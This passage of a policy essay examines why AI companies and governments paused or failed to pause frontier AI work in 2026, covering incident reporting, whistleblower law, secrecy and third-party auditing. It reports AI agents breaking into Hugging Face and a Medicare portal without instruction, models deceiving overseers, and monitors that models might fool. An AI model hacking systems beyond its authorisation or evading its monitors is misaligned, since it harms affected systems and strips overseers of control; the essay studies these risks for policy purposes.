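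The evidence is weakest for Meta. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security. He said this while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together. A company that wants to avoid an industry-wide rule has a reason to publicize its own restraint, so his remark is weak evidence of why Meta delayed the model or what it gave up by doing so.

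### How the halts compare

| Halt | Reason the company gave | Length | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: release of Mythos | Its hacking ability | February to June | A safer version for release |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible hacking ability | Two weeks, and until August 28 for the largest run | Better monitoring and isolation, and more evidence of alignment |
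| OpenAI: release of GPT-6 Astra | Possible, then confirmed, Critical hacking ability | 27 days from warning to release | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient |
| OpenAI: training and internal use | A model reached the internet | 11 days | Repair of the flaws found in testing |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | From September 28 | A better balance between capability and unauthorised behaviour |
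| Anthropic: pretraining | A higher standard of alignment and security | At least six weeks, to January | Enough progress on both to satisfy Anthropic |

In every case, the company that wanted to continue also decided whether it had met the condition.

Public exposure doesn't explain all of the halts. The Hugging Face incident was already public when OpenAI announced its August pause, but outsiders learned of Astra's hacking ability from OpenAI and of the pretraining delay from Anthropic. Both companies could have said nothing and continued working, at least for a while.

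Both companies also held back work when the other was not pausing. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold for two weeks after Anthropic, one of its closest rivals, said it saw no need to pause. OpenAI's two earlier pauses made Anthropic's later delay of pretraining somewhat safer commercially, but OpenAI had resumed work by then.

Most of the halts did not affect internal deployment. OpenAI's September pause, the shortest of the halts, is the main exception. Companies may avoid internal pauses or keep them short because they use their best models to help build the next ones.

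All the halts were short relative to the pace of AI progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even if a six-week delay stopped all progress, a company improving its models twice as fast would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end the company would still make about 15% more progress than before.

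### Caution, reputation or a cheap gesture?

The simplest explanation is that the leaders were worried and stopped. It fits the long delay of Mythos and OpenAI's effort to break its own defences in September. Amodei (2026) also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that it could build AI safely, "we would stop". Moving more than 100 people to safety work is stronger evidence of worry than a statement like this, because it is harder to do.

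A more cynical explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic were protecting their reputations as they prepared to go public. Tech Trenches lists a series of Anthropic's warnings that came around the time of a product launch or a step towards going public, but admits that it can't prove anyone timed them. The company made so many announcements in 2026 that some were bound to fall close together.

The order of events doesn't fit this explanation very well in Anthropic's case. If the company had wanted to impress investors with its caution, it should have publicised the delay before selling them shares. Instead, in October it mentioned the delay among the risks in its S-1, where it warned that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. Amodei published an essay about the delay 11 days after the listing. In August, as the listing approached, Anthropic had insisted that it didn't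 need to pause. In early September it loosened some safeguards that had annoyed customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that some of Anthropic's investors had also wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings.

The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of Amodei's essay doesn't establish that investors reward caution. Anyone who had read the S-1 already knew about the delay, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to them.

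A company's reputation among its staff may matter more than its reputation among investors. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and that even more of its researchers would leave without a pause. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems and several other senior people. If a leader stops work to avoid losing researchers, stopping serves her own interests.

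The halts may also have been too brief for any company to lose its lead. Amodei disputes this, calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. However, delaying the start of pretraining by six weeks may not delay the finished model by as much, because a company can use the time to prepare later stages. It can also use the idle chips to serve customers. Anthropic is the only source for the original November date, so outsiders can't rule out that the schedule had slipped for ordinary reasons. Tech Trenches, which is critical of Anthropic, cites the legal risk of a false statement in an S-1 as a reason to believe that the schedule did change.

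Under the decision rule from earlier, even a purely selfish leader might stop briefly. The leader in that example would lose 1 unit from a full halt and 20 in a catastrophe, and the halt would lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. She continues, because that reduction is worth only 0.4 units to her. But suppose that her engineers fix the most obvious flaws in the first few weeks of a halt, which brings half of the reduction for a tenth of the loss. Those weeks would gain her 0.2 units and lose her 0.1, so she stops. The remaining months would also gain her 0.2 but lose her 0.9, so she restarts. If she also counted the 10,000 units that everyone else would lose in a catastrophe, the remaining months would be worth about 100, and she would stay stopped.

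We would therefore expect short halts even from a selfish leader who sees the danger clearly. They refute the claim that companies always put their own interests ahead of warning signs, but not the claim that companies do so when they have a lot to lose by stopping. Mythos is the best counterexample to the second claim, since four months is a long delay in this industry. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, warns that circumstances sometimes leave Anthropic little choice in ways that aren't obvious. A shortage of chips, for example, would also be a reason to release an expensive model slowly.

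Company records could help separate these explanations. If leaders were sincerely cautious, the records should include some halts they never publicised, and internal messages should be more about the danger than about press coverage. If they were mainly protecting their reputations, the messages should be about investors, staff and regulators, and the halts should cover the work outsiders had heard of, while similarly risky work continued elsewhere in the company. If the companies gave up little by halting, planning documents should have the next model due on about the same date as before.

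Outsiders will have one way to test the three explanations for the delay without any records. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if Anthropic's progress on safety and security isn't good enough by January. If pretraining starts on time, all three explanations will remain possible. If Anthropic extends the delay while a rival releases a better model and customers start to leave, the extension will be hard to explain as anything but caution.

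## How do governments weigh a halt against losing an advantage?

The companies' halts in 2026 were short partly because each company's rivals could carry on. A government can order every developer in its country to stop at the same time, which leaves only foreign rivals.

Under the earlier decision rule, a halt should be more attractive to a government that can stop all the country's developers than to a single company. When one company's halt removed 2 percentage points of risk, its leader stopped only if she would lose more than 50 times as much in a catastrophe as by halting. If a government's halt removed 6 points, that threshold would fall to about 17. A leader who would lose 20 times as much would therefore continue as a chief executive but stop as a president. However, a president loses different things by halting.

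### What officials stand to lose

American officials mention the lead over China more than any other stake. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal in October that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He argued that coming second would increase the danger from America's adversaries, while being first would help the country deal with it. This applies the argument about careful companies to countries, and it implies that halting raises the risk. Chinese officials could say the same about the United States, and each side could be right about its own security while the race makes both less safe.

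Officials also worry about growth and markets. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the White House's June limits on the release of some models "hugely bearish" for investors, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Investors may pay less for AI companies if the government can delay their best products, and many voters own those shares through pension funds.

Elections can push officials toward a halt or away from one. Khaleej Times reports that voters are pressing lawmakers to curb or slow AI because they fear it will displace workers and upend society. An official who expects a halt to be popular has a selfish reason to order one, even on weak evidence.

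Fear of blame can also make officials too cautious. Critics have long argued that the public blames drug regulators for approving a harmful drug but rarely notices the patients who die waiting for a good one. An official who ignored a warning about AI before a disaster could expect similar blame. But that would depend on what she had known, so she might prefer not to ask, like the players in the dictator game who chose not to see the stranger's payoffs.

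### Gambling for resurrection

Some leaders carry on with a losing war because they would be removed from office if they stopped. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke called this "gambling for resurrection" in a 1994 article. If a modest defeat is enough to bring down a leader, a crushing defeat is little worse for him. He may as well fight on in case the war turns in his favor, even though his country bears any extra losses.

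Hein Goemans extended the idea in *War and Punishment* (2000), a study of the First World War. He argued that the temptation is strongest for leaders who are neither democrats nor secure dictators. Democratic leaders who lose a war usually just lose office, and secure dictators can often survive a modest defeat through repression. Leaders in between risk exile, prison or death even after a modest defeat. Goemans's main example is Germany, whose leaders expanded their war aims as their prospects worsened.

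The theory predicts that some leaders won't respond to a warning sign about AI. Suppose a president will lose the next election unless AI brings an economic boom first. If he orders a halt, he has a 5% chance of staying in office. If he lets the companies continue, there is a 25% chance of a boom, a 10% chance of a disaster and a 65% chance that nothing much changes. Continuing raises his chance of staying in office from 5% to 25%, so he doesn't order a halt.

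A test then shows that the chance of disaster is 30% instead of 10%, and the chance that nothing much changes falls to 45%. His chance of staying in office is still 25%, so he can believe the test completely and have no selfish reason to act on it.

Now suppose a more popular president will win unless there is a disaster. Her chance of winning is 90% if the companies continue and 85% if she orders an unpopular halt, so she also lets them continue. But the same test lowers her chance if they continue to 70%, which is less than the 85% she would have with a halt, so she orders the halt.

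The comparison with war fails in several ways. A leader who gambles for resurrection is already losing, whereas American officials think their country is ahead and want to protect its lead. The theory better fits a country that has fallen behind, which may have little to lose by cutting safety. The Constitution also bars President Trump from winning another presidential election, so voters would mainly judge his party on AI. And if voters want AI to slow down, a halt could keep a struggling leader in office.

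Goemans's leaders also feared being killed if they stopped fighting, whereas a leader who continues AI development could die in a catastrophe it causes. A president who believed this would expect to lose much more from a catastrophe than from an election defeat.

### What Washington did in 2026

Trump publicly opposed a slowdown throughout the autumn. By mid-September he had rejected guardrails on AI, saying that the only one needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. On September 29, according to the Associated Press, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. His two main arguments, according to Khaleej Times, are that a slowdown could help Chinese firms and that law enforcement can deal with people who misuse the technology. Only the second addresses danger, and it doesn't cover cases where AI causes harm without human direction, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without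 being told to.

Yet Trump's administration had already restricted several models. In June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI then released it in stages. A similar directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 returned on a limited basis after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". The same month, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of the models' hacking abilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

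These restrictions drew criticism from Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, who warned publicly that the country was abandoning its strategy for winning the race "at our peril". Axios pointed out that two evaluations had found Chinese systems already matched the best American ones at cybersecurity, so the limits might hold back only American companies. The White House imposed them anyway, which is good evidence that officials don't always put the race first.

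A government gives up less by restricting access to a model than by stopping its training. The company can keep building the next model, and the armed forces may be able to use a model that the public can't. The White House did not stop training in June, so its decisions don't show what it would do if a warning sign justified stopping it.

The restrictions also followed no published standard. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear rules but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". When officials decide case by case in private, outsiders can't tell whether they cleared a model because it was safe or because they favoured its developer.

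Other parts of the government began looking for evidence. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), opened an investigation into several AI companies, and lawyers expect him to demand documents and testimony from executives, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Those records could show when executives first knew about the break-ins. The investigation concerns unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, so it is better suited to punishing a company that misled people than to halting a dangerous model. Ferguson has also warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

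That month the United States also announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, after Trump met President Xi Jinping. Reliable news about a rival's incidents and pauses could make a halt seem less risky, since a leader may continue only because she assumes the rival will. Neither government agreed to slow down, though, and Trump made his vow not to stifle AI four days after the announcement.

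### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. The department demanded "all lawful use" of Anthropic's model Claude, but the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then formally declared Anthropic a "significant supply chain risk" on March 3, and his department banned contractors from using its products in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

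Anthropic sued over two designations the department had made under different laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one because that law covers sabotage by "an adversary", which didn't describe a company enforcing its contract in good faith. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The second law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that Anthropic had done this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that the court also rejected Anthropic's claim that the department was retaliating against the company for its views on AI safety.

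The ban therefore remains in force. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and on November 18 the administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably hear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

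The dispute was about permitted uses, so the department wasn't ignoring a warning sign. The department also had a reasonable argument. Many people would rather have an elected government than a supplier decide which lawful things an army may do, and commanders need software that won't refuse an order during an operation.

The ruling could still discourage a future halt. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the court asked whether a supplier might deny, disrupt or limit functions that the government considers necessary. A developer that withdrew a military model because of signs of misalignment might fit that description. No court has considered such a case, and officials might be grateful for the warning. But other developers will know that Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

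### The White House Accord

On September 29 six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The one-page document asks each company to take four steps:

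1. Monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and misalignment, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. Have an outside auditor or evaluator check the same things.
4. Have an independent committee of its board receive both sets of findings and make sure that the company acts on them.

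The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says only that its measures might become law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single way of testing, and Gan noted that it does not limit speed. None of its four steps specifies what finding would require a halt.

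On October 4 Trump put Clayton in charge of a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who have 120 days to report to the president. Clayton said on October 17 that the group was considering mandatory incident reporting. As an example, he cited Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. He also told developers, "If your product does that, you are responsible," rejecting the excuse that a model had acted by itself.

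Officials met the signatories again on December 3 and announced the first deadlines. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that date, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If they keep to these dates, the Accord will have produced something outsiders can check within about four months. But each company hires its own auditor, and the published commitments include no penalty for missing a date.

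Clayton's position is awkward because Trump told the group to make sure that America "continues to lead the World", while Clayton calls it "the cop on the beat". The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar combination of roles, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought promotion had weakened its regulation. Clayton seems to want both roles. He said on *My View with Lara Trump* on October 17 that the government should stay informed without "holding people back", according to MeriTalk.

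### The European Union's different stakes

The European Union has less to lose from a halt in frontier AI development, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. It has also gone further in regulating them. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

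The act, however, exempts military and national security uses, along with most research on a model before it goes on the market. The Commission could keep a dangerous model away from European customers, but it could do little about the same model's training or internal deployment in California.

European officials have also made concessions to industry. A law that took effect on July 27 postponed the act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Businesses had complained about the burden, but the technical standards were also late, which is a fair reason to wait. The contrast with Washington is only weak evidence that governments regulate more readily when they have less to lose. The EU regulated privacy and chemicals more strictly than the United States long before anyone was racing to build AI.

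### Secrets about AI risk

Governments, unlike companies, can make it a crime to reveal warning signs. If a developer reports a dangerous finding to an intelligence agency and the agency classifies it, only people with clearance and an official need to know may see it. In the United States, a few members of Congress may get a briefing, but they can't discuss it with voters or most of their staff. Other developers may never learn that their own models could have the same fault. Similar secrecy kept Chernobyl's operators from learning about an earlier accident.

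Classification also means fewer people can notice when an official is rationalising. If concern that a halt would help China leads her to judge a threat minor, the experts who could correct her may not know the threat exists. American rules forbid officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can't easily enforce a rule about documents they haven't seen.

A case from December 2026 shows both the problem and the reasons for secrecy. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). An official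 wouldn't say which companies had found the weaknesses (Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing on something that was "a big deal", but that he couldn't give all the details yet (WPXI, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*).

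Lausson (2026), in *La NSA ne veut pas qu'OpenAI et Anthropic aillent trop loin*, relays a New York Times report that the NSA had privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their research on breaking encryption and leave the rest to the agency. Such a halt could also give the government an advantage. The NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so a weakness that only it understands is valuable to it.

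The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had secretly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company. By then, somebody had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. Criminals and foreign hackers later used the tool in attacks around the world, including WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals.

Publishing everything would be dangerous too. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the web, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI models. Attackers rushed to exploit them, and some organisations took their sites offline, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*. A weakness in encryption could be worse, because banks and software makers need time to test a replacement. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research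 officer, reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and told staff to stop using the company's models on encryption problems.

Keeping a weakness secret doesn't stop other people from finding it. Free Press Journal notes that outsiders can run some of OpenAI's models on their own computers and publish what they find. Open research also helps defenders. On November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on an advanced type of encryption, after showing drafts to independent cryptographers and the government. The attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains, so nobody could use it. The MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR that only attempts like this would make people trust encryption more (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

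The decision to publish a warning sign should depend on whether it would help somebody cause harm. A method for breaking encryption or making a pathogen would, but evidence that a model deceived its overseers usually wouldn't, so an official who classified that evidence would need a reason other than danger to the public. Even when a method has to stay secret, officials can often publish how serious the danger is and what people should do about it. The NSA did some of this in December when it told organisations which encryption to replace, but it gave outsiders no way to check its claim that the threat wasn't immediate.

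The case for keeping a method secret also weakens with time. Once organisations have replaced the faulty encryption, publishing the method would put fewer people at risk, although spies could still use it to read messages they had copied earlier. If officials still won't explain the discovery to Congress at that point, they will have a much weaker claim to be protecting the public.

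## How can evidence reach people who lose nothing by acting on it?

Company leaders may lose money by acting on a warning sign, and officials may lose an advantage over a rival country. People who would lose neither could judge the same evidence more fairly, but they have to see it first. Staff can take it to them, the law can require the company to report it, or outsiders can inspect the company for it.

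### Staff who speak up

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he resigned that spring. He said the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Chief executives sign many documents, so he may not have read these closely. Within days OpenAI told former staff that they could keep their equity, and it released most of them from the promise. But the threat could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out,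 because the company had no reason to take equity from anyone who signed and said nothing.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the dangers they worried about involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after those channels had failed.

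California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes it somewhat easier for evidence to reach people who lose nothing by acting on it. It protects an employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also let these employees report anonymously, and must pass the reports to their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

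This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of the most serious incidents. An engineer who finds a warning sign while fixing the training software may not qualify, and contractors don't. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but mainly when they report illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators among the people staff can safely give evidence to.

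That last gap may already have mattered. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee who gives an evaluator confidential material for the sake of safety may still be breaking a rule. Outsiders can't judge without knowing what the employees shared. Balesni also wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders, which could be true even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is correct.

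The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people. It would protect contractors and former staff across the country when they tell regulators or Congress about security flaws or dangers, and it would stop companies from using contracts to take these rights away.

The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees, and it lets them go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. Ignoring an alarming finding could be a breach even if the finding itself reveals nothing illegal, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The directive probably does little to protect the job of a researcher in San Francisco.

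Legal protection also has a mixed record in other fields. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator (7%). Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or lost responsibilities.

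Financial rewards seem to encourage people to report wrongdoing. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers from a fraud, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. But a reward could help offset losses that legal protection doesn't prevent. Suppose an AI researcher owns $10 million in shares and thinks that speaking up carries a 30% chance of losing them. Her expected loss is $3 million, and a law that halved the risk would still leave her expecting to lose $1.5 million.

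The health care rewards would be hard to copy for AI because they are paid out of recovered money. A researcher who reports, before anyone gets hurt, that a model has deceived its overseers may provide the most valuable kind of warning without recovering any money to share. A government could pay her a fixed sum instead, but it would need someone competent to decide which warnings deserve one.

### Reports that the law requires

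A reporting duty doesn't depend on one employee's courage. Three sets of rules now require AI companies to report serious incidents, or soon will.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
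| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Private reports at intervals |
| The EU's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | A description of how the developer uses the model, including to build other models |

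The code's shortest deadline is for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A serious cybersecurity breach has a deadline of five days.

An official in California's Office of Emergency Services owns no shares in the AI company a report concerns and has no product to launch, so she loses nothing by taking the report seriously. But she can't order the company to stop. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every 12 minutes during the first nine months of 2026.

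The larger weakness is in what counts as an incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model or a theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, counts if it kills or injures somebody. Deception counts only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agent that got into the Australian Medicare portal injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that California's law didn't require it to report anything.

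The company also makes this judgement first. A leader who has already persuaded herself that her model is safe will probably conclude that its deception doesn't materially raise the risk, and then the official will never hear about it.

SB 53 treats concealing a danger somewhat differently from rationalising it. It forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company makes them in good faith and they are reasonable in the circumstances. A company that knowingly hides a danger can't use this exception, but one that has sincerely convinced itself the danger isn't real meets the good-faith condition, so a court would have to decide whether its belief was reasonable.

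OpenAI has adopted a better rule. In a framework for disclosing incidents, published on September 16, it promises to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. So staff don't have to agree that something is dangerous before they report it. The rule is voluntary, though, and OpenAI can change it.

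Officials who don't trust a company's reports can go to court. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under consumer protection and public nuisance law, and called the Hugging Face break-in "only one of 80 known incidents". He also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI replied that every major developer has the same problem, that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

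These are allegations, and an elected attorney general may gain from suing an unpopular company. But a lawsuit can bring out internal messages, which no incident report has to include. Lawsuits are also slow, so they are more useful for establishing what executives knew last summer than for deciding whether a model is safe to run today.

### What companies reveal about internal use

Incident reports come after something has gone wrong. Regular reports on internal deployment could show a danger earlier, but Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code specifies what information about internal use a company has to disclose.

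They propose a list of questions about the models' capabilities, how staff use them, the safeguards and who is in charge. For example, a company would explain:

- how its internal models score on public tests of the skills needed to automate AI research
- whether the models work for seconds, hours or days without a person steering them
- what share of the changes to its main training system a human expert reviews
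- whether it has checked that a model can't consistently fool its monitors
- which worrying behaviour it watches for, and how it plans to respond

The company would report test scores after each major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that came sooner. It would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

The question about planned responses is especially useful for detecting rationalising. Suppose a company tells a regulator in May that it will stop a test if agents start sending each other unauthorised messages. If the company sees such messages in June and continues the test, the regulator can compare that decision with the promise the company made before it had a reason to make excuses.

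However, these reports might have missed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one that does sensitive work for the company, such as research or producing training data, and these agents were taking a test. To learn about such cases, a regulator would also have to ask about models during training and testing.

Companies have some fair objections to disclosure. A report that most of a company's computing has moved to internal research could push its rivals to do the same, and a detailed account of its monitors could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them. Charnock and colleagues answer that regulators can receive such details in private. They admit that companies may still fear that a regulator will dislike what it reads, but argue that companies gain from finding problems early. That is probably true over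 several years, though an executive with a launch next month may disagree.

The answers are also limited by what the company knows. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic couldn't have listed them on a form because it didn't know about them.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

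Sending in outsiders is therefore attractive, but it matters who hires them. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since the 1990s, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential to pollute to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what would happen if plants neither chose nor paid their auditors.

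They worked with the regulator for two years and divided 473 plants at random into two groups. Plants in one group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid all the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee that was higher than plants had usually paid.
3. They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
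4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particulates, the fine dust that comes out of chimneys. According to the repeat measurements, 59% were.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. Plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount compared with how much plants differ from each other. The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

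Some auditors worked in both groups during the trial, and they reported more honestly under the new system. So a few dishonest people can't have written all of the old system's false reports, and replacing those people would not have solved the problem.

A simplified example shows why the same auditor might behave differently. Suppose an auditor earns 100 a year from a plant and hopes to keep it as a client for ten years. If she reports that it is over the limit, there is a 50% chance that it replaces her, so honesty has an expected cost of 500. If she lies, there is a 5% chance that the regulator catches her and she loses 2,000. Lying therefore has an expected cost of only 100, so she lies. If a central body assigns her next plant at random, honesty costs her nothing. If the chance of getting caught also rises to 20%, lying has an expected cost of 400, and she tells the truth.

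Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Higher fees may have helped because a proper audit costs more than a fake one. The plants also had a reason to care what the auditors found, since the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports another trial in Gujarat, in which the same four economists arranged for inspectors to visit a random group of plants more than twice as often. Average emissions hardly changed, apparently because the regulator saved its heavy penalties for extreme polluters, which it was already good at finding.

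Auditing an AI company is harder than measuring smoke. Gujarat had a legal limit, and a second team could repeat a reading with the same kind of instrument. AI has few agreed limits, and METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 5 to 40 hours even before METR considered other ways to count cheating. With this much uncertainty, an assessor who wants to please the company can choose the milder of two defensible readings without lying, and a repeat check may not expose her.

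### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

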